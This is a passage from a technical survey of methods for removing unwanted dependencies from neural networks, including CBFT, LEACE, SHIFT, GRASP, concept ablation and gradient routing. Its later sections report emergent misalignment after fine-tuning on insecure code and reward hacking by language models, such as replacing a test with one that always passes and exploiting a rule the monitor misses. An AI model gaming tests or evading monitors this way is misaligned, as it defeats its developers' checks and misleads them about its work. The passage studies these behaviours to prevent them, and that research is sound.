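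*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) studies how far fine-tuning on clean data changes the way a network reaches its answers. It uses interventions that each change one attribute of the input, such as the background or the shape of an object. A network is invariant to an intervention if the change doesn't raise its loss, and two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions. For example, if two bird classifiers both score 97% on ordinary photographs but only one fails when the backgrounds are shuffled, they are mechanistically dissimilar.

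They then relate this to the positions of the two networks in the space of possible weights. Take the straight line between the two sets of weights:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t running from 0 to 1

Two networks are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. If the loss rises along the way, there is a barrier between them. Two networks can have a barrier between them even if they work the same way. For example, the model f(x) = abx computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = b = −1, but halfway between these settings both weights are zero, and so is the output. Neural networks have many such symmetries, since reordering the neurons in a layer changes the weights but not the function. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that linear connectivity typically fails for the raw weights but often appears once researchers account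 for these symmetries.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains after this correction, the two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. They show this for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data, and offer experimental evidence for larger ones. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that two networks without a barrier between them may still use different mechanisms, so the absence of a barrier can't prove that a dependency has survived.

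The researchers drew a small box on CIFAR-10 photographs, in a position that revealed the label. They trained networks on these images, then fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on photographs without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, a network usually stayed linearly connected to its starting point and still responded to the box. With a large one, it crossed a barrier and became invariant to the box. The researchers warn that large learning rates are also likely to damage the useful features, so that fine-tuning needs almost as much data as training from scratch. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) makes a related claim about the benefit of large rates when the core feature always predicts the label and the spurious cue only sometimes does.

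A small learning rate changed the mechanism only when the box had matched the label in every training image. In that case the network had learned nothing about the objects themselves, so it had to learn something new during retraining.

Connectivity-based fine-tuning, or CBFT, tries to force the change without a large learning rate. It minimises the sum of three terms:

L = L_clean + L_barrier + L_invariance / K

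where K is the number of classes. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean examples. For the second, the program picks a random point on the line between the current weights and the original ones, measures the loss there on the original training data, and penalises any difference from 1. This pushes the network to a place from which a barrier separates it from its old solution. The barrier doesn't determine what the new solution will be, so the third term pulls together the average representations of each class with and without the cue.

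Lubana and colleagues compared CBFT with other methods on networks for which 60% of the training images had contained a box. Every method received 2,500 clean photographs. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Last-layer retraining | CBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7 | 71.6 | 74.1 |
| Box matches the label | 98.4 | 95.1 | 71.5 |
| Box in a random position | 23.6 | 36.3 | 73.4 |
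| Box kept, photograph replaced | 83.4 | 57.1 | 8.8 |

A network that ignores the box should score about the same in the first three rows and near 10%, which is chance for ten classes, in the last. CBFT comes close to this. The ordinary fine-tuned network still identified the "right" class from the box alone 83.4% of the time, and a developer who saw only its 75.7% accuracy on clean photographs would not have known.

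The comparison is unfair to last-layer retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues' procedure requires examples in which the cue is present but uninformative, but here it was applied to examples with no cue. CBFT also used the original images with boxes, which its other two terms require. The result is good evidence that clean data alone can fail to remove the reliance, but it doesn't establish that CBFT beats last-layer retraining on a properly balanced set.

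CBFT was also less successful on CIFAR-100, a harder task with 100 classes, where the box's colour and position together indicated the label. After CBFT, networks trained with a box in 60% of images scored 42.7% on images without a box and 65.0% on images with a matching one, so they still relied on the box. Networks trained with a box in 90% of images could still identify the class from the box alone 46.0% of the time, where chance is about 1%.

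*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, presents CBFT as a promising way to move a model away from spurious correlations. Lubana and colleagues tested it only on cues they had added to the images, and left tests on natural cues to future work. Their central claim about barriers remains a conjecture for networks of realistic size.

### When there are neither labels nor clean examples

Several methods described as needing no group labels still use them to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Just Train Twice, for instance, trains a network, finds the examples it got wrong and trains a second network that sees those examples more often. Its published worst-group accuracy, with group labels used for tuning, is 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. When Gourabathina and colleagues ran it without group labels, it scored 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA, below the 57.6%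 that ordinary training scores on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that a developer who has group labels should use them to train the model, since a method that needs them for tuning saves no labelling.

Gourabathina and colleagues propose an alternative called MARLA, which uses only the ordinary labels. It sets aside 20% of the training data, runs an ordinarily trained network on it and gives each example the weight

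exp(γ(1 − p))

where p is the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. With γ at 4, an example at p = 0.10 counts about 30 times as much as one at p = 0.95. The program then finds the few directions in the network's representation along which the heavily weighted examples vary most. It learns a correction to the network's output that can depend only on those directions, and leaves everything else as it was.

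Without any group labels, this raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 90.1% on Waterbirds and from 57.6% to 82.8% on CelebA. Restricting it to a few directions helped, since a version that retrained the whole last layer reached only 82.0% on Waterbirds.

MARLA assumes that when a network assigns a low probability to an example's label, the shortcut is the cause. Mislabeled examples also get low probabilities, so if a dataset has many of them, the correction could target label errors instead of the shortcut. Like any repair to the last layer, MARLA also can't add a core feature that the network never learned.

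A developer without group labels also can't tell when a repair makes the model worse. On records of patients with heart attacks and related conditions, an ordinary network scored 93.3% in its worst group. Just Train Twice lowered this to 67.2%, and automatic feature reweighting, a variant of last-layer retraining that gives more weight to examples with high losses, lowered it to 52.7%. MARLA scored 94.2%, but its difference from the ordinary network is within the variation between runs.

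### Stopping a language model from picking up the feature

The methods described so far repair classifiers with a fixed set of answers. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) addresses language models that pick up an unwanted trait from their fine-tuning data. Its main example is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about ethics, history and personal life.

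Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain this by how the data came about. The person who compiled the code asked for hidden vulnerabilities, as if from a malicious programmer. That one decision determined both the task, writing vulnerable code, and a persona present in every example. Within the data the two always occur together, so training can't separate them. A model's answer y to a prompt x can be seen as a mixture over the personas p that it might adopt:

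P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, p) · P(p | x)

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the malicious persona for every prompt, including prompts unrelated to code. The best evidence for this account is a control in which Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as teaching material, and the broad misalignment didn't appear.

To find the persona without labels, the method examines what fine-tuning changed. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weight matrices and learns a small addition ΔW to each. This addition is roughly the sum of the pushes from all the training examples. The examples all push in the same direction towards the persona, but their pushes towards a varied task point in many directions. Suppose each of 1,000 examples pushes with strength 1 towards the persona and with strength 1 towards one of 25 unrelated subtasks, with the examples split evenly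 among the subtasks. The pushes towards the persona add up to 1,000, but those towards any one subtask add up to only 40. The persona should therefore be the strongest single pattern in ΔW.

A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, extracts this pattern as a pair of directions, v for what the pattern responds to and u for what it writes to the output. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that their match with the true directions, where 1 is perfect, is at least

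1 − 2‖μ‖ / (α√r)

apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here α is the strength of the persona's average push, ‖μ‖ is the strength of the task's average push and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. In the example, α is 1, ‖μ‖ is 0.2 and r is 25, so the match is at least 0.92. If every example taught the same subtask, ‖μ‖ would be 1 and r would be 1. The bound would then be −1, which guarantees nothing.

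The developer next discards the fine-tuned model and repeats the fine-tuning from the start. This time, the training program removes from each gradient matrix G the part that lies along the pattern:

G ← G − (uᵀGv) uvᵀ

This method, called GRASP, keeps the model from learning to rely on the persona more than it did before, but doesn't delete what the model already knew about the persona. Erasing the concept from the model's activations would remove that knowledge too, even where the task needs it.

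The first test of GRASP used a coding model with 32 billion weights. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. After three epochs with GRASP, none were. The model still wrote vulnerable code, which was the intended task, 92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers instead found the direction from labelled answers, misalignment fell to 0.6% after one epoch but rose back to 3.3% after two.

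In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%. The third test used financial advice from Reddit, selected so that 70% of it leaned to the political right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, it rose only to 0.397. On a scale of 0 to 5, the quality of the financial advice was 0.99 with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning. But the model had scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning, so it did better on both measures without being trained on this data.

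GRASP assumes that the unwanted feature pushes the model in the same direction in every example, that the task is varied, and that the feature's link with the task is much more surprising under the model than the task itself. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets where these assumptions plausibly hold. In a narrow task, the strongest pattern could be the task itself, and removing it would prevent the model from learning. The strongest pattern could also be a trait the developer wants, such as a consistent tone, so someone still has to inspect it and decide whether to remove it. Because GRASP only blocks new reliance, it can't repair a dependency the model acquired in pretraining.

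### Adjusting reliance by instruction

Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, let a user tell the model what to ignore. They train several LoRA additions, each for one kind of evidence, such as the plot of a film or the look of its poster. An instruction such as "focus on the story" sets a gate between 0 and 1 for each addition. To train the gates, they need a list of feature types and a second set of labels, which another model produces by guessing from the spurious cues alone.

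The gates respond to instructions. When the model was told to focus on core features, its predictions were 2.6 times as sensitive to the core gates as to the spurious ones, and when it was told to ignore them, less than half as sensitive. Chung and colleagues also report that removing spurious features from the input changed predictions less with their method than with others.

This is weak evidence that the dependency is gone. The sensitivity measure covers only the gated additions, and the frozen original network underneath can still use the cue when every spurious gate is closed. Worst-group accuracy would show whether the model gets the right answer when the cue is misleading, but neither measure tests this. FiLoRA may be useful for adjusting a model's behaviour, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to remove a dependency without checking worst-group accuracy.

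### Comparing the methods

The accuracies below are for the worst group, before and after retraining. They come from different studies with different baselines, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Data needed | Cost | Waterbirds | CelebA | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | A group label for every training example | Full training, usually several runs to tune it | 63.7% → 91.4% | 47.8% → 88.9% | Little or no gain if the network fits its training data perfectly; no direct protection for unlisted groups |
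| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set with group labels | Minutes, after one pass to compute representations | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% | The core feature is missing from the representation, or the examples lack the cue |
| MARLA | Held-out examples with ordinary labels | Slightly more than ordinary training | 69.1% → 90.1% | 57.6% → 82.8% | Wrong labels; core feature missing from the representation |
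| CBFT | The original data and a small set without the cue | One fine-tuning run with two extra loss terms | Not tested | Not tested | Removed the cue only partly on CIFAR-100; no tests on natural cues |
| GRASP | The fine-tuning data only | Two fine-tuning runs | Not tested | Not tested | Narrow tasks; dependencies from pretraining |

For a classifier, last-layer retraining is usually the best method to try first, even if the developer has to label a few hundred examples. It takes little compute, and if it fails on a properly balanced set, the developer will probably have to retrain the earlier layers too.

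## Editing the dependency out of the network

Retraining changes a network indirectly, through the examples a developer selects. A developer who can locate the unwanted feature inside the network can also remove it there. Some of these edits work on a trained model, while others have to be in place during training.

### Linear concept erasure

Suppose a network reads short biographies and guesses each person's profession, and its developers don't want it to use gender. At a given layer, the network represents each biography as a list of numbers, x. The average of x usually differs between women and men. A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the numbers with a threshold, can use that difference.

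Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that linear classifiers lose this advantage exactly when x has the same average for every value of the concept Z. No linear classifier can then predict Z with a lower average loss than a constant guess that ignores x. The result covers every convex loss, including the logistic loss. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal with the smallest possible edit, measured by mean squared distance:

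r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

- μ is the average of x over the data.
- W is the whitening matrix Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of x. It rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction.
- W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which undoes the whitening.
- P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened data covary with Z.

The formula therefore centres and whitens x, picks out the part that covaries with the concept, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from x. A concept with two values takes up at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. If c lists the covariance of each item of x with Z, and Σ has an inverse, the formula becomes

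r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

Belrose and colleagues give a two-dimensional example. The first item x₁ and the concept Z are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the second item is x₂ = x₁ + Z. All the averages are zero and c is (0, 1). Σ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so cᵀΣ⁻¹ is (−1, 1) and the denominator is 1. LEACE therefore subtracts x₂ − x₁ from the second item and leaves the first alone:

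| Z | Original x | Second item set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

After either edit, each point is equally likely to have come from either value of Z. But zeroing x₂ moves the points by a mean squared distance of 2, while LEACE moves them by only 1, because it preserves the part of x₂ that comes from x₁ and has nothing to do with Z.

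### What linear erasure leaves behind

Making the averages equal doesn't always remove the concept as completely as in this example. Suppose two items of x are each +1 or −1 at random, and the concept is whether they match. Both items average zero whether they match or not, so LEACE changes nothing, but a later layer can still compute whether they match, in the same way as XOR. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can prevent every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept without destroying useful information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated.

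The guarantee is also limited to average loss and doesn't cover accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still rank one group above the other when their averages are equal. Suppose three women score 1, 1 and 1 on some weighted sum, and three men score 0, 0 and 3. Both groups average 1, yet a threshold of 0.5 classifies five of the six people correctly. Training a linear classifier on that score with a convex loss wouldn't find this threshold, but someone who looked for it could.

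Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on real biographies by erasing gender from the last layer of BERT. The classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They measured bias by comparing how often the classifier was right about women and men in the same profession. The typical difference fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the difference went back up to 0.158.

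This rebound is consistent with the theorem. LEACE equalises the averages for women and men across the whole dataset, but female and male nurses can still have different averages, and a new classifier can learn to use that difference. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* treats a guarantee that holds within each task label as a separate requirement. Developers who erase a concept should therefore refit the classifier before measuring what remains.

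Erasure can also remove the core feature. If every nurse in the data is a woman and every professor a man, using LEACE to stop a linear classifier from recovering gender also stops it from recovering profession. The developer needs data that includes some male nurses or female professors. When gender and profession are correlated but not identical, a variant called SPLINCE preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label while still equalising the average representation across values of the unwanted concept.

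LEACE is easiest to trust just before a final linear layer, because no later nonlinear layer can decode what is left. If it is applied earlier in the network, later layers can turn nonlinear traces of the concept back into a form that a linear classifier can read. Belrose and colleagues address this with "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer. The developer fits the edits in order, from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes the inputs to later layers.

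Belrose and colleagues tried this on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In the 30-billion-weight version of LLaMA, an early open language model, scrubbing raised the loss from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.62. The model clearly depended on the linear information, though this dependency was useful. They leave open whether a model trained with such edits in place would learn to store the concept nonlinearly.

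### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

LEACE requires a label for the unwanted concept, so the developer has to know what to look for. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed a method called SHIFT for cases where nobody knows in advance. It uses sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of many possible features:

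x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Each vᵢ is the fixed direction of one feature, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. The term b is the same for every input, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. On any one input, nearly all the fᵢ are zero. People can often work out what a feature responds to by reading the passages that activate it most, but this rarely works for single neurons.

SHIFT first looks for the features that drive the classifier. If m is the classifier's loss, setting feature i to zero changes m by roughly

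−fᵢ · ∂m/∂fᵢ

A computer can estimate this for all the features at once, without ablating each one. Marks and colleagues used a slower version that evaluates the gradient at ten points between fᵢ and zero, because a single gradient was inaccurate in the earliest layers. A person then inspects the most influential features and decides which are irrelevant to the task. The program sets those to zero and can then retrain the classifier on the original data.

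Marks and colleagues tested this on biographies in which all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels gave no way to separate profession from gender. The classifier used representations from Pythia-70M, a tiny language model by current standards. SHIFT found 67 influential features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women.

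They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often the answer matched the person's gender, whether or not it matched their profession, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
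| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The retraining result is the most informative. The classifier was retrained on the same biographies from which it had learned to use gender, and gender still predicted every label, but it didn't go back to using gender. The ablation must have removed most of the gender information that was easy to use. Last-layer retraining could not have achieved this with the same labels, because it needs examples in which gender points to the wrong label.

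The test involved only two professions and one small model, and gender is a concept that reviewers recognise easily. SHIFT also needs sparse autoencoders for the model, which take a lot of compute to train. The ones in this experiment failed to reproduce between 1% and 15% of the variance in the representations, and a reviewer can't inspect a cue in that remainder.

### Blocking a direction while the model learns

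Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), a method from 2025, blocks an unwanted direction during fine-tuning so that the model can't learn to rely on it. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent the concept, each activation h becomes

h ← h − VVᵀh

at the chosen layers. The concept then can't influence anything that comes after the block. The gradient passes back through the same projection, so it has no component along V either, and training doesn't strengthen the weights that write to those directions. A robot's safety filter has the same effect when it clips an unsafe action, but here the developer wants the learning to stop.

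*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a test of this kind of block. The researchers found a set of directions connected with a misaligned persona and projected them out at every step of a fine-tuning run that normally causes emergent misalignment. The rate of broadly misaligned answers was 0.0%. Blocking a random set of directions of the same size gave a rate of 27.5%, almost exactly the same as with no block. Blocking the persona directions also reduced the number of question clusters with misaligned answers from 58 of 83 to zero.

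The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the random control. Random directions probably carry much less of the model's normal activity than the persona directions do, so blocking them disturbs the model less. Some of the improvement could therefore come from general disruption. A better control would block other directions that the model uses as heavily as the persona directions.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) instead discourages the model from strengthening a fixed set of internal features. Across six fine-tuning datasets, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, with no measured loss in quality or in performance on the intended task. But the misalignment came back when fine-tuning continued for long enough, so a short run can make a block look more reliable than it is. The researchers found signs that the model was now using other features or layers, and their modifications restored only part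 of the protection.

Unlike GRASP, a block on activations also takes away what the model already knew about the persona, and the model's other weights may adapt to working without that knowledge. Developers who plan to lift the block afterwards should measure safety and task performance without it.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, avoid the search for an unwanted ability by choosing in advance where the network will learn it. In its simplest form, the method multiplies each gradient by a mask:

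θ ← θ − η m(z) ⊙ ∇ℓ(θ; z)

Here z is a training example, and the mask m(z) contains a 1 for each weight that the example may change and a 0 for every other weight. ⊙ means item-by-item multiplication. If z is about viruses, for instance, the mask might allow changes only in one small region of the network. The whole network still helps compute the output. After training, the developer deletes that region and may briefly retrain the rest to repair any damage.

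Routing is useful because labels are usually incomplete. If developers could label every unwanted example, they could leave those examples out of training instead. Once the region contains features for viruses, those features also activate on unlabelled virus texts. They lower the loss on those texts, so the rest of the network gets a weaker training signal to learn the same thing. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It resembles gradient starvation, but here the developer uses it deliberately.

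In one gradient routing experiment, researchers trained a language model so that learning to predict the word "California" could change only the weights that write to a single entry of the representation in chosen layers. Afterwards, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also closely aligned with that entry, although the researchers had routed only "California". In another experiment, they tried to remove a small model's ability to predict stories about forests. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, routing removed more of this ability than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data did, but it also harmed performance on other stories.

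In their largest model, which had 0.7 billion weights, they routed 20 word fragments connected with virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units at first raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text, more than the 1.69 on biology texts from a hazardous-knowledge benchmark. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then trained it for 20 steps on two of the biology texts to see how much knowledge returned. Loss was still higher than before the deletion, by 0.182 on biology texts and 0.032 on web text. Perplexity was about 20% and 3% higher, respectively, so the removal was selective but far from total.

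The researchers also trained an agent to reach diamond squares and avoid ghost squares, but only some episodes revealed which kind it had reached. Ordinary training taught it to avoid ghosts only where it could tell that the reward depended on the type of square. With routing, they used the labelled episodes for each kind of square to train a separate module, then used only the diamond module. This worked about as well with labels for 5% of squares as the alternatives did with six times as many.

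### Later versions of gradient routing

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed the method in two ways. They masked the gradients of the weights directly, whereas the original language-model experiments blocked gradients at the activations, which also disturbed learning elsewhere. They also switched off the disposable region on examples they were confident were harmless, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.

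Researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and routed biology articles to one attention head and 64 other units in each block. At any given level of general performance, deleting these parts removed more biology knowledge than leaving the articles out of training. Restoring that knowledge took 350 steps of further training, compared with 50 after a common method that scrambles a finished model's representations of a topic. Training with routing took about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

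In a smaller model that learned English and Spanish, the researchers measured how much unlabelled Spanish leaked into the part they kept. When they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, that part learned as much from those 144 million tokens (words or word pieces) as an ordinary model would from 965,000, less than 1% as many. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is thousands of times smaller than a frontier system.

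*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for use with an existing model. The researchers freeze the model's weights and add two small sets of new neurons, one to keep and one to delete. They target reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers intended. A monitor flags some of the hacks, and flagged attempts update only the neurons that will be deleted.

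In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then return its solution with a program for testing it. The monitor detected when the model cheated by replacing the test with one that always passes, but missed when it deleted the rule that each number may appear only once. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped using trivial tests but deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. When they instead used routing and then deleted the disposable neurons, hacking of every kind fell almost to zero. In a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the resulting model's success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

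The monitor's output never changed the reward, so training did not favor hacks that avoided detection. The model learned the hack that the monitor could detect, and since that already earned full reward, training gave it little incentive to find others. It therefore learned to cheat mainly in the disposable neurons. When both sets of neurons learned from every attempt, the model still hacked about 22% of the time after deleting the disposable neurons.

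Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents, half of which contained hacks. They labelled only a fifth of the hacks. When a prompt asked the finished model to cheat, it did so in none of 99 tasks, while a model trained only on honest records cheated in about 30%. However, they ran each method only once, and without such a prompt, the models trained with most methods cheated too rarely to compare. The researchers had also chosen reinforcement learning tasks in which penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often developers would need routing.

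Developers have to plan gradient routing before the training stage in which the model would learn the unwanted behaviour. In the original method, that meant before pretraining, but Ward and colleagues' version lets developers wait until the start of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Developers who discover the dependency afterwards have to repeat that stage.

### Weighing the risks

All of these edits can damage abilities the developer wants to keep, and the amount of damage depends on how the edit is done. When Belrose and colleagues scrubbed parts of speech with an older method that ignores correlations between features, the LLaMA model's loss rose to 3.16 bits per byte instead of 1.96. In gradient routing, useful skills can end up in the part the developer deletes. Ward and colleagues reduce this risk by also training the model on separate tasks with the disposable neurons switched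 off. When they omitted this step, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of six simple environments.

Removal can also be incomplete. SHIFT and LEACE edit a trained network, which may contain other copies of the cue or compensate through self-repair. Blocking a direction during fine-tuning prevents the model from learning the behaviour one way but creates pressure to learn it another way, as *BLOCK-EM* found. Gradient routing creates less of this pressure because it lets the model learn the behaviour in a chosen part of the network. It can still fail if what the model learns from labelled examples doesn't carry over to unlabelled ones.

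SHIFT depends on human judgement, so choosing the wrong feature is a particular danger, but labels don't guarantee a better choice. When Marks and colleagues used balanced data to automatically select the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, worst-group accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 76.0% when people chose the features. Automatically selecting 55 neurons gave only 41.5%. With gradient routing, absorption makes missing labels less harmful, but it can also draw in related knowledge that the developer wanted to keep, as when "Oregon" was drawn in along with "California".

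For a finished classifier, SHIFT is most useful when the developer has no examples in which the cue is misleading. If the developer has such examples, last-layer retraining is simpler and doesn't require anyone to interpret the network. LEACE suits a known, labelled concept that the developer can erase just before a linear output layer. For a new training run with incomplete labels, gradient routing has the best evidence of resisting later recovery, although that evidence comes from small models.

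## Withdrawing a training scaffold without losing what it taught

Developers can usually control how strongly a scaffold acts, so they can gradually reduce its strength to zero while training continues, a method called fading. Some networks lose most of their ability if the scaffold is removed abruptly. Others, including a language model with 7 billion weights, have kept working after researchers deleted a component all at once and briefly retrained them.

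### Fading a positional bias

The recall networks of Yang and colleagues are the clearest case in which the manner of removal determined the result. Their accuracy fell from 77.2% to 9.5% without the learned positional bias, which is one term in the attention score between positions i and j:

Sᵢⱼ = (Qᵢ · Kⱼ)/√d + g Bᵢⱼ

Here Qᵢ and Kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the network computes at the two positions, and their product measures how well they match. Bᵢⱼ is the learned bias for the distance between the positions, and g is the gate. When g is zero, the network has to find the right value through matching alone.

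In the main fading schedule, the researchers held the gate at 0.5 for 600 steps, lowered it in a straight line to zero over the next 450, then trained for 2,550 more steps without the bias. They compared this with other ways of setting the gate. All the scores below come from tests with the gate at zero, averaged over three to five runs:

| Gate during training | Accuracy without the bias (%) |
|---|---|
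| Zero from the start | 9.1 |
| Set freely by training | 9.5 |
| Held at 0.5 throughout | 11.4 |
| Held at 0.5, faded over steps 600 to 1,050, then zero | 73.4 |
| Faded evenly from the first step to the last | 61.7 |
| Held at 0.5, switched to zero at step 600 | 9.7 |
| Held at 0.5, switched to zero at step 1,050 | 29.3 |
| Set freely for a full run, then zero for 2,550 extra steps | 17.8 |

The networks switched at step 1,050 are the most useful comparison. They trained with the bias for as long as the faded networks and had the same 2,550 steps without it, but scored 44 points lower. Early training with the bias and long training without it were therefore not enough to match the faded networks. The switched networks' scores also varied widely between runs, with a spread of about 13 points either side of the average.

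These results don't look like simple entrenchment. If the dependency had only become harder to remove over time, the networks switched at step 600 should have recovered best, but they did worst. They had probably learned too little with the bias for any of it to carry over. The finished networks did worse than those switched at step 1,050, but their gates had also been free to rise above 0.5 during training, so we can't attribute the difference to the longer training.

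The shape of the fade mattered more than its exact timing. Fades that began anywhere between steps 400 and 800 gave 73% to 75%. A straight line, a cosine curve and a convex curve all gave about 75% or 76%, but lowering the gate in two jumps gave 21.2%, and results with a concave curve were unstable. If these names describe the gate's value plotted against time, a convex fade slows down as it approaches zero and a concave one speeds up. This suggests that the last part of the fade needs the most care, although the researchers ran each shape only three times.

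They also turned the bias back on after retraining the networks without it for 2,550 steps, and accuracy was 61.9%. So the networks had kept much of the old solution and learned very little that worked without the bias.

### The continuation argument

Yang and colleagues explain the benefit of fading by comparing it to continuation, a method from numerical mathematics for solving hard problems. One first solves an easier version of the problem, then changes it into the hard one in small steps, updating the solution after each step.

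Let L(θ, g) be the loss when the weights are θ and the gate is fixed at g. Suppose the network has settled at the bottom of a valley in this loss, at weights θ*(g). The gradient is zero there:

∇L(θ*(g), g) = 0

Changing the gate changes the loss, so the bottom of the valley moves. To find out how far, we differentiate the equation with respect to g:

H · dθ*/dg + A = 0, and so dθ*/dg = −H⁻¹A

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, which describes how steeply the valley curves. A is the rate at which the gradient changes as the gate changes. When the gate goes from gₜ to gₜ₊₁, the bottom of the valley therefore moves by about

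Δₜ ≈ |gₜ₊₁ − gₜ| · ‖H⁻¹A‖

Gradient descent can bring the network back to the bottom of the same valley if this displacement is small enough, but if it is too large, the network may end up in a different valley, where it can't do the task. In the main schedule, each step of the fade lowered the gate by about 0.0011, while the abrupt switch was 450 times as large.

A model with one weight illustrates this displacement. Suppose the output is w + g, the target is 1 and the loss is ½(w + g − 1)². The best weight is w = 1 − g. H and A are both 1, so the best weight moves as far as the gate does. If a developer lowers the gate from 0.5 to 0 in five equal steps, the best weight rises from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Switching the gate off abruptly moves it by 0.5 at once. If the output were w + 3g instead, A would be 3, and the same change in the gate would move the best weight three times as far.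 A safe step size therefore depends on how strongly the component affects the rest of the network.

Like the earlier two-weight model, this one doesn't explain why a network might fail to recover, because its loss has only one valley and w reaches 1 even after an abrupt switch. A lasting failure needs a loss with several valleys or long, flat stretches. Yang and colleagues suggest that in the finished networks the bias had taken over retrieval, so the gradient at zero barely pointed towards the changes that would have built a replacement.

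The argument fits the results, but the researchers didn't measure H, A or the width of the valley in their networks. The argument also requires the loss to curve upward in every direction around the bottom, which is often not true of neural networks. In a model that computes abx, for instance, doubling a and halving b leaves the loss unchanged, so the valley has a flat floor.

Yang and colleagues examined three faded networks every 300 steps. In all three, a head first directed substantial attention to the correct value at step 1,500, well after the fade had ended at step 1,050. Ablating a single head first caused a clear loss of accuracy at step 1,200, but that change could have begun during the fade, because the previous check was at step 900. The researchers conclude that the new retrieval mechanism consolidates only after the bias has gone. If so, the network still has part of the solution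 to learn when the fade ends, but the fade has left it able to do so. This would help to explain why fading until the last step, with no training at zero afterwards, gave only 61.7%.

### How far the recall result extends

The result held in a larger network with 265,000 weights, which scored 73.1% after fading and 10.2% after free training. It also held on a second retrieval task, in which the network predicts what will follow a symbol by finding what followed it before. Faded networks scored between 83.0% and 96.9% on this task, depending on how often symbols repeated.

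Fading hardly helped on a third task, where the network had to work out a linear function from examples. After free training, the loss was 0.0656 with the bias and 0.1296 when it was removed, so the networks had come to depend on it. But networks trained without the bias from the start reached 0.0722, and networks trained with fading did only slightly better, at 0.0646. A large rise in loss when a scaffold is removed is therefore not evidence that the scaffold was necessary.

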